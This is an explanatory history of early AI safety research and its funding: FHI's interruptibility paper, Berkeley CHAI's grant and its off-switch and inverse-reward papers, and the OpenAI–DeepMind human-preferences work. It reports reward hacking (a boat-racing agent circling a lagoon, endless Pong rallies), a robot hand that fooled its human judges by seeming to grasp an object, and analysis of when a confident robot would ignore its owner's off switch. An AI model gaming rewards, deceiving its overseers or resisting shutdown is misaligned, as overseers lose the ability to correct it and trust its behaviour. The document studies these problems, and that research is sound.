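Leike and Orseau wrote a paper with Lattimore and Hutter on how agents can learn in very general environments. It won Leike the best student paper award at UAI 2016, the conference where Orseau and Armstrong presented their paper. Conferences choose papers months ahead, so Leike and Orseau had almost certainly started working together before FHI hired Leike. He might well have gone to DeepMind even if FHI had not hired him. After he joined DeepMind, he co-wrote the human-preferences paper.

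DeepMind's interest in safety gave FHI researchers the colleagues they needed, people who worked on machine learning every day. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted whether there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI members began taking part in AI conferences and publishing there partly in response.

### The Tamas fellowship and FHI's other money

Alexander Tamas, the investor thanked in the paper, supported fellowships besides Armstrong's. An article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark lists Daniel Dewey, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, as an Alexander Tamas Research Fellow at FHI, and FHI's 2016 review gives Evans a similar title.

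The size of the fellowship does not appear to be public. Neither FHI nor Oxford gave a figure when they announced the paper, and Sandberg, who gives amounts for most of FHI's large funders, gives none for Tamas. Sandberg reports that private individuals had donated £760,000 before 2016, and that a private donor added £225,000 to a programme on future technology. If these sums include everything Tamas had given by then, his donations came to less than £1 million, spread over several years and at least two researchers. This is only a rough upper limit, because Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income seems to leave out some grants.

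Evans's job titles also show that a named post may match the work only loosely. When he wrote about ignorant and inconsistent agents in 2015, he was an FHI-Amlin fellow. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study systemic risk in insurance. By the end of 2016 Evans had a different sponsor, as a Tamas fellow, but was still working on AI and human preferences.

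The main cost of "Safely Interruptible Agents" was paying two people for their time, since the work involved no experiments and didn't need large computers. DeepMind employed Orseau, and Tamas's donation presumably covered much of Armstrong's post. The donation can't explain the original idea, because Armstrong's 2010 report came out the year before FHI hired him. But it could have let him keep working on the problem, which may have mattered a good deal, because few other employers would have paid someone to think about off switches for machines that did not yet exist.

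The importance of Armstrong's link with MIRI is harder to judge. He lists MIRI as an affiliation on the paper, but FHI's press release, the university's announcement and the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) all omit it. This may simply be because a research associate is not normally a full member of staff. Still, the paper continues work Armstrong had done with MIRI researchers, and someone who read only the press releases would think it came from Oxford and DeepMind alone.

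FHI as a whole had many funders, and most of them were not paying for technical AI safety.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Long-term effects of future technology |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
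| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | Awarded 2015 | Several projects, mainly the centre shared with Cambridge |
| European Research Council | €2 million | Current in 2017 | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Awarded March 2017 | General support |

FHI also raised £1.4 million in new pledges during 2016, some of it for subjects far from computer science. For example, the donor Luke Ding offered to pay the philosopher William MacAskill's salary for five years.

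Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI came too late to pay for the interruptibility paper, but the paper may have helped FHI win it. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives FHI's collaboration with DeepMind as one of the reasons for the grant, because DeepMind was a leading AI organisation. FHI was then spending about £1 million a year. It planned to add £1 million of the grant to its reserves, which stood at £327,000, and spend most of the rest on junior staff.

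Open Philanthropy also thought that FHI's technical skill in machine learning was somewhat limited, that its junior researchers got little guidance, and that much of its best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. A joint paper with a DeepMind scientist at a respected conference was good evidence against the first concern, but it was only one paper, and Orseau may have supplied much of the technical skill.

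### The big red button

The paper attracted far more attention than most conference papers. FHI counted over 100 media articles, and Hassabis and Shane Legg both pinned tweets about it. In *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016), MIRI listed coverage by BBC News, Newsweek, Gizmodo and others, and called the coverage "often hyperbolic".

TechRadar's *Don't panic* is a fair example. The headline said Google was building a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, and the article joked about stopping a robot army on its way to the world's capitals. It also described the work as part of the DeepMind system that had recently shown its skill at Go. Orseau and Armstrong had assumed that a switch existed and studied how a learning agent would respond to it, but they had not built one.

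They had partly invited this by using the phrase "the big red button" in the second sentence of their abstract. FHI's press release gave calmer examples. An engineer training a Mars rover on Earth might repeatedly switch it off and carry it back to the start, but would not want it to learn to expect this, since nobody could do it on Mars. A delivery vehicle should not learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

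DeepMind's name almost certainly explains much of the coverage. TechRadar put Google in its headline and left out Oxford, and even Oxford's announcement opened with Google DeepMind. Coverage on this scale could help FHI attract donors and recruits, but it can't have helped the paper get into UAI, which had accepted it before the press covered it.

### Later funding and closure

FHI did not close for lack of money. In October 2018, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, promised FHI up to £13.3 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. FHI was to get £6 million at once, and more money was set aside for recruiting staff.

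FHI never spent a large part of the money. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and the freezes it then imposed. He recalls that FHI staff once had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. From 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. It made some exceptions, and Open Philanthropy lists a further $3.1 million for FHI's programme for young researchers in 2021.

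Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives a more mixed account. The magazine that published it itself receives money from Open Philanthropy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Another former staff member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI had constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university.

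The university suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had sent in 1996 and had since apologised for. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and let him return. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision. The university said publicly only that it had reviewed how best to organise its research.

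## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and its Open Philanthropy grant

In 2016, Stuart Russell was already working at Berkeley with two colleagues and a doctoral student on how machines could learn what people want, but he lacked the money to open a centre. Open Philanthropy provided the money that August. By the end of 2017 the group had three papers at major conferences. The grant can't be credited with all three, because the group had released the first as a preprint two months before receiving it.

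### The August 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy awarded UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI under Russell. That was more than three times the largest award in FLI's competition. Seven other professors joined as co-investigators or collaborators: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. The centre included all three of Hadfield-Menell's advisers. The launch notice on CHAI's website, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 29 August 2016.

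The proposed topics were close to the group's existing work. CHAI might study how a machine could learn values from several sources at once, such as text and video, or how it should handle goals that contain vague words like "health". It might also study human inconsistency, which Evans had worked on, and how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

Open Philanthropy was more interested in building the field than in any particular result. It expected a centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to give people already working on the subject more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream AI. Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. This is fairly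 weak evidence, because unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often.

Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than Russell, and it thought he had a good reputation throughout the field. That reputation might have helped his papers with referees even without the grant.

Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. The Leverhulme money was spread over ten years, at $150,000 a year. Most of the total was already committed or soon would be. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so it could cover the first-year budget only if CHAI spent it faster at the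 start.

Without Open Philanthropy's grant, CHAI would probably have opened a year or more later, if at all. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide much soon. The main alternative was the NSF. Russell had applied for one of its Expedition grants, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but final proposals were not due until January 2017, the decision would take at least a few months more, and the competition was stiff. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait. This is the funder's own account, which Berkeley staff reviewed before publication. Neither side had much reason to play down the grant's importance, but the dates and sums make the account believable.

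Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast so that it could later check its judgment. It gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good. The grant page gives no outcome, so it is unclear whether anyone scored the forecast. The spending condition was demanding, because $2 million was nearly twice what the grant provided in an average year. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support, which suggests that it was satisfied with CHAI's reputation, but CHAI may still have been spending less than $2 million a year in August 2018.

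### A game in which only the person knows the reward

The group's first paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes the usual way of learning a reward from behaviour. In an interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell explains the change with the example of a robot that watches someone get up, wash their face and fetch a coffee in the morning. If the robot infers the person's reward and simply adopts it, the robot will wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a useful robot would have the person's coffee ready.

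That mistake is easy to fix. A more serious one is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people behave as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them will probably try to teach it.

The paper therefore treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. They act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players try to maximise the same discounted sum of rewards, so their interests never conflict.

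The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A person values p paperclips and q staples at

θp + (1 − θ)q

where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly better. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would infer a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person loses 0.02 at the start but ends up 4.08 better off. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.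 Someone acting alone would have no reason to do so unless θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaviour that is best in isolation can be a poor choice in their game between a human and a robot. They also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information, which is hard but much easier than planning for two agents who know different things. However, the reduction treats both players as programmable. They acknowledge that nobody can program the human, but suggest that the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

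In a simulation, a program standing in for the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game, and the robot then had to act on what it had learned. The researchers tried 500 random reward functions in each condition. The robot did better when the program chose a route that would teach it than when the program collected as much reward as it could. On a map with two good areas, for example, the program went straight to the better one and stayed there when it was collecting reward, but visited both when it was teaching. No people took part, so the experiment didn't test whether people would teach the robot well.

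### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same idea to a single decision. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Take an office robot that is about to shred a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 to its owner, who wants the clutter gone, and a 30% chance that it would cost the owner 20, because some of the papers matter. Switching off is worth 0. The owner knows which papers matter and always makes the right choice. The robot's expected values are:

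- Shred at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, which is the expected loss that the owner prevents (0.3 × 20). The robot is trying to do what is best for the owner, and the owner's decision gives it information it lacks, so it does not need a separate instruction to respect the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the advantage of waiting Δ and define it as

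Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person, E is the robot's expectation, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. With a perfectly rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that was 99% sure about the papers would gain a little by waiting, since waiting would be worth 9.9 and shredding at once 9.7.

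People make mistakes, so suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e. For the first robot, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 if e is below about 46%. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, which is more than 9.7 only if e is below about 2%. The more confident the robot is, the less often the owner can be wrong before ignoring the owner becomes the better choice. Sometimes people would want a robot to ignore the human. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

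The paper itself uses a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, which measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the value of the action. The second is the expected loss from letting the person overrule the robot's best guess at random.

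Under this formula, designers still need the robot's uncertainty to be accurate, not as high as possible. In the preprint, the same researchers show that a robot that exaggerates its own uncertainty will often propose the wrong action, and that it loses more value the more options it has.

A robot that is uncertain what a person wants can have good reason to wait for that person, even one who makes mistakes. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell by a philanthropy that later supported his work, misreports this result. It describes the only solution as convincing the AI that the person is perfectly rational, which is true only if the robot is certain what the person wants.

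Orseau and Armstrong had asked how to stop interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. The Berkeley group asked when an agent that understands its off switch would have a reason to leave it alone, and described the two results as complementary. Earlier work by Armstrong and MIRI researchers had, at best, made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley robot has a reason to keep the switch working because it treats the person's decision as information. It would lose that reason if it treated the switch as something that is triggered at random.

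The theorem still depends on what the robot believes at the start. If it assigns zero probability to the papers mattering, it sees no benefit in asking. In 2021, five years after he and his advisers released the first paper, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that many failures come from this kind of omission. A social network, for example, may measure how much people use it but not how much they regret using it. He also said these games were mainly a tool for analysis, and that building current systems this way would not by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty were too weak.

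### A written reward as evidence

The third paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), deals with a person who tries to write down the reward and leaves something out. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She chooses a reward function that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. Her function assigns lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes that value literally may drive straight in.

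Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a particular function if it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces on those maps, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the test maps had no lava, a true reward that heavily penalises lava fits Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot cannot tell which is right, so it chooses a route that would be acceptable under the worst of the likely possibilities.

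For example, suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the route through the lava takes 4 steps, and the route around it takes 8. If the robot took the written reward literally, and that reward gave lava a value of 0, it would choose the short route and lose 4 instead of 8. But if entering the lava might subtract another 10, the short route could lose 14, so the robot goes around.

In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, robots using the method entered it less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Every version did worse when Alice's reward relied on a program that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because that program could label lava as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution is also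 a drawback, because it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava.

### What the money could have caused

The acknowledgments in the published papers show how the group's funding changed.

| Funder credited | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | *The Off-Switch Game* | *Inverse Reward Design* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | No | Yes | Yes |
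| FLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSF graduate fellowship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSF Career Award | No | Yes | No |
| Berkeley Deep Drive Center | Yes | Yes | No |
| DARPA | Yes | No | No |
| US Air Force Office of Scientific Research | No | No | Yes |

Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, wrote for FLI that Open Philanthropy would be CHAI's primary funder. *PI Pieter Abbeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from TerraSwarm, a research programme that also funded Abbeel, adds that grants from Leverhulme and FLI would pay for some of CHAI's research. The credit to CHAI in the first paper therefore probably refers mostly to Open Philanthropy's money, but it could include some from Leverhulme and FLI.

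The authors added that credit after the June 2016 preprint. Open Philanthropy's money could have paid for late revisions or the trip to the conference, but not for the main ideas, which were already in the preprint. Since NIPS met in December, the referees had probably read the paper before the centre existed. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times before 2016, and those talks may have encouraged him, but they provided no money for salaries.

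Other funders were in a better position to affect the first paper. FLI was already paying Russell for related work, and DARPA's money also came early enough. The paper lists the DARPA contract number as N66001-15-2-4048. US defence contract numbers normally include the fiscal year, so DARPA had probably awarded the contract by the end of September 2015. The programme was called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, which does not sound like it was about human values, so DARPA may have been funding other work in the group when its money also helped with this paper.

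The main cost was probably people's time. Hadfield-Menell had an NSF fellowship, which supports a student and leaves the choice of topic fairly open, and his advisers were salaried Berkeley professors. The university and the US government together probably paid for more of the first paper than any donor worried about AI did, though without the sums this is only an estimate.

Hadfield-Menell's account of the work's origins also points to an early start. He told Filan that he had worked on motion planning for robots earlier in his doctorate. When Filan asked about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals, Hadfield-Menell replied that this was part of the motivation for the first paper, but that such ideas could not "get through peer review in 2015". The referees read the paper in 2016, so he may have been off by a year, or he may have been thinking of when the work began. Either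 way, he remembered the work as predating CHAI.

His remark also helps explain why the paper reads so much like ordinary robotics. By February 2017, NIPS had published it, and Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had less reason to be careful. The abstract for a Cambridge talk on their work mentions both the short-term value of consumer robots and a possible existential risk from superhuman intelligence. But this need not mean that attitudes had changed, because a speaker doesn't have to satisfy referees as an author does.

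Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis gives some idea of what his advisers contributed, but not of who first thought of the game. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) thanks Russell for always taking time to discuss the bigger picture behind a project, Dragan for teaching him to be rigorous in experiments and for her insight into how people and robots interact, and Abbeel for pushing him beyond his comfort zone. Polite thanks prove little, but these fit the first paper, which combines Russell's long-standing interest in inverse reinforcement learning with the kind of question Dragan studied. The author order doesn't settle the question either, because the preprint lists Dragan second and Russell last, while the conference record reverses them.

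The timing is less clear for *The Off-Switch Game*. Its preprint came out in November 2016, about three months after the grant, and the conference version followed in August 2017. Open Philanthropy's money could have paid for some of the writing and for the later revisions. But *The Off-Switch Game* applies the game from the first paper, and Russell had already made the basic point in a June 2016 *Scientific American* article, where he wrote that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The group would probably have written this paper without the grant, though perhaps more slowly.

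*Inverse Reward Design* is the paper that the grant is most likely to have helped produce. It appeared at NIPS in December 2017, more than a year after CHAI opened, and its authors included a newcomer to the series, Smitha Milli. But the authors also credit FLI, the Air Force and the NSF. The same group had already produced two papers on related ideas, so it might well have written a third without the grant.

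### Renewals and the centre in 2026

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted the grant to draw more people into the field, so judging it by these papers alone would be a little unfair. In 2019 it gave CHAI another $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support with a grant it now lists as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it updated in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the yearly average of the first grant but about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had hoped to reach. The three grants total about $17.7 million.

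Some people did follow the path Open Philanthropy had in mind. A short Boston University biography describes Dylan Hadfield-Menell as an associate professor at MIT, where he runs a research group on AI alignment. In his thesis he thanks CHAI's staff for helping him manage his research, and names Milli among nine collaborators besides his advisers. Filan, another of Russell's doctoral students, recalls that long conversations with Hadfield-Menell in his first years at Berkeley shaped how he saw research on existential risk. A centre makes this sort of contact easier. But Hadfield-Menell was already working on the subject before CHAI opened, and Filan had helped with Evans's textbook, so neither is a clear example of someone the centre recruited.

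CHAI was still operating in 2026, when its 2021 grant was due to end if it ran for its full term. Its recent finances are hard to follow because its website, where it asks for support, lists only one annual report, for May 2022 to May 2023. In 2016, Open Philanthropy could think of nobody else likely to fund the centre, but Russell himself has since found other backing. Schmidt Sciences lists him as a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme, which also supports a project by Hadfield-Menell on how AI systems might manipulate people.

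## OpenAI and DeepMind: learning from human preferences

The Berkeley group had argued that a robot should treat a person's choices as evidence of what that person wants, but had tested this only in small simulations. In June 2017, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind reported a way for people to teach agents built from deep neural networks by choosing between pairs of video clips. In their preprint, they describe the method as a special case of the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in which the person can only state preferences. They left that remark out of the conference version.

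Christiano, Amodei and Brown did the work at OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg at DeepMind, although the printed affiliations suggest a different split. The preprint gives a private email address and no institution for Brown, and the proceedings list him under his next employer, Google Brain, which, like DeepMind, was one of Google's AI research groups. The proceedings therefore show four authors from Google's groups and two from OpenAI.

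### How two rivals came to write a paper together

Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI and DeepMind had very similar research agendas. Both concentrated on reinforcement learning, had safety teams, and thought more than most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. That made them natural competitors. Wiblin asked how to avoid a race in which each neglected safety to stay ahead, and Amodei replied that the joint work was "in part motivated by the idea of the orgs working together". He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought friends at rival organisations could settle disagreements before they became conflicts.

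So the paper had a diplomatic purpose as well as a scientific one, and these friendships may have done more to bring it about than any grant. Amodei didn't say who proposed it or how the six divided the work, but there are a few clues. Christiano, the first author, had won his small FLI grant in 2015 to study a closely related problem. The contractors who compared the clips were instructed to message "@tom" if the clips ran out, so Brown probably looked after the system that collected their answers. It is harder to work out what the DeepMind authors did.

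Amodei and Christiano had set out the problem a year earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they wrote with researchers at Google, Stanford and OpenAI. Amodei told Wiblin that he had been unhappy with how abstractly people discussed AI safety, and he thought many machine learning researchers mistook it for a fear of machines rising up against their creators. He wanted problems researchers could test on existing systems and that would still matter for much more powerful ones.

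One of these was reward hacking, which he illustrated with a boat-racing game. The player scores points by hitting targets along the course, and an agent trained on the score learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting targets without ever finishing the race. Another was that people don't have time to judge everything an AI system does. The human-preferences paper was an attempt to make progress on both. According to the discussion notes *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei worried that AI would get much better at predicting and acting while researchers still had little experience giving it complicated goals.

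Amodei said that most people at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Some took the new paper as proof that it was possible. Others thought it was just machine learning and could not see the connection to AGI. Their reaction was a problem for Amodei inside OpenAI, but looking like ordinary machine learning probably did not hurt the paper with referees.

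Leike had come to the same kind of research from the opposite direction. His doctorate was on AIXI, the idealised agent that Orseau also studied. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he recalled that DeepMind's successes with Atari games and Go had persuaded him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. Very little theory explained why it worked, so he decided that experimenting on existing agents would do more to make AI safer than proving more theorems.

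### From a choice between clips to a reward

The agent starts by acting at random in a game or a simulation. Every so often, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. A neural network called the reward model learns from these answers to predict the reward for each of the agent's actions. The agent then trains on the predicted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. As its behaviour changes, the person compares new clips and the reward model keeps learning.

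To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose an agent is learning Pong, a simple tennis game. It wins a point in clip 1 and loses one in clip 2, and an early version of the reward model gives the clips total rewards of 2 and 1. The model predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer clip 1. Training penalises the model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the model more. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the researchers discard comparisons that the person could not judge.

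People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction in this example from 73% to 71%. In the preprint, they compare the basic formula to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one of them will win.

Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ affects the prediction. If the model added 5 to the reward for every step, both totals would rise equally and the probability would stay the same. The person's choices therefore can't determine the overall level of the reward, and the researchers rescale it before the agent trains on it.

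To make good use of people's time, they also trained several reward models, usually three, and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Asking for comparisons instead of scores was more successful, because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how many points a clip deserved.

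Much of the method came from earlier work. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, who had asked people to compare whole runs of an agent's behaviour. Wilson and colleagues had used short clips in 2012, but only with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues' new contribution was to make the approach work with deep reinforcement learning, on much harder tasks, with a practical amount of human time.

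### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To test the method, the researchers took tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent, so that they could use it to measure how well the agent had done. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle because a network might have learned to read it. They also stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended. The agent had to work out the aim of the task from people's choices.

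Contractors supplied most of the human feedback. For the Atari games, they played the game for five minutes, then compared clips and chose the one in which "better things happen". They usually answered in three to five seconds. The researchers also ran a version in which a program gave the answers, always choosing the clip with the higher hidden reward.

The eight simulated robot tasks included walking, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually led to success later. People sometimes taught better than the program did. On one task, contractors were told to prefer clips in which a robot called Ant stood upright, and this turned out to be more useful than the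 bonus for standing in the original reward function.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each.

| Game | How the agents did compared with ordinary training on the score |
| --- | --- |
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 answers from the program |
| Seaquest | Came close eventually with the program's answers, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close eventually with the program's answers, but never got past the first level with human ones |
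| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot with the program's answers, but never matched it |
| Enduro | Did better with human answers |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points for overtaking. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. Qbert was probably difficult because a clip of one or two seconds can be confusing. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the program's, or slightly worse.

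The evidence on feedback from real people is thinner than the evidence on simulated feedback. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. Results in reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs, so small differences between the human and simulated results don't mean much. An author also gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks because time was short.

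The Atari experiments support the claim that people had to judge less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. The agents trained for 50 million steps, and people saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. That is 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

These tests all used tasks that already had a reward function, but the method is most useful when nobody knows how to write one. The researchers taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, but the resulting flip was much less elegant. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

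The agents could also exploit mistakes in the reward model. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had been trained on the play of an untrained agent, and nobody corrected it when the agent began to behave in new ways. Regular feedback during training helps because people can spot such behaviour and rate it lower.

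That only works if people can see what is going wrong. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This worked for that task, but an equivalent fix would be much harder to find for a system doing something its judges don't understand.

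### Two announcements

DeepMind announced the paper on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI did so a day later. In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the paper the first result of an ongoing collaboration on technical AI safety. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI said the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on topics that "touch on long-term AI safety". Neither laboratory named a next project or set a date, so the plan committed them to little. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit for its safety team.

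OpenAI and DeepMind were both fairly open about failures in their announcements. OpenAI described the deceptive robot hand, and DeepMind described the endless rallies in Pong. But DeepMind's announcement does not always match the paper. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, and listed the backflip among the behaviours people could teach this way. In the paper, the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours came from the authors themselves. The contractors had no special knowledge of the method, so non-experts could probably have taught a backflip too, but the authors didn't test this.

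The announcement also gave the share of behaviour that a person has to review as about 0.1%, but it was 0.55% for Atari and about 1% for the backflip. The backflip took 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 45 minutes of footage, out of the roughly 70 hours of simulated experience that OpenAI reported. On the other hand, DeepMind understated the method's results when it said that the method had failed completely on Breakout. The agents improved substantially there, though less than they did with the real score.

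Journalists preferred a more dramatic story. Axios summarized a Wired report under the headline *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), but quoted Amodei saying nearly the opposite, that the best way to prevent disasters was to study the "relatively mundane things that go wrong" in current systems.

### What the laboratories paid for

In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting and encouraging the collaboration, and name no outside grant. Google's parent company, Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, therefore paid for DeepMind's part of the work, while donations funded OpenAI's.

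Teaching an agent one Atari game from human feedback cost about $61. The researchers used a virtual machine with one graphics processor, which cost about $700 a month to rent from Google's cloud service. Training took about a day, or roughly $25 of computing. People took about five hours to make 5,000 comparisons, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, already more than the computing.

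The whole project needed many more runs than that, because the researchers repeated experiments, tested variations, and must have had failures they didn't publish. But even 200 runs would have cost only about $5,000 in computing. Christiano's $50,000 grant from FLI could have covered that several times over, so a university group could have afforded these experiments.

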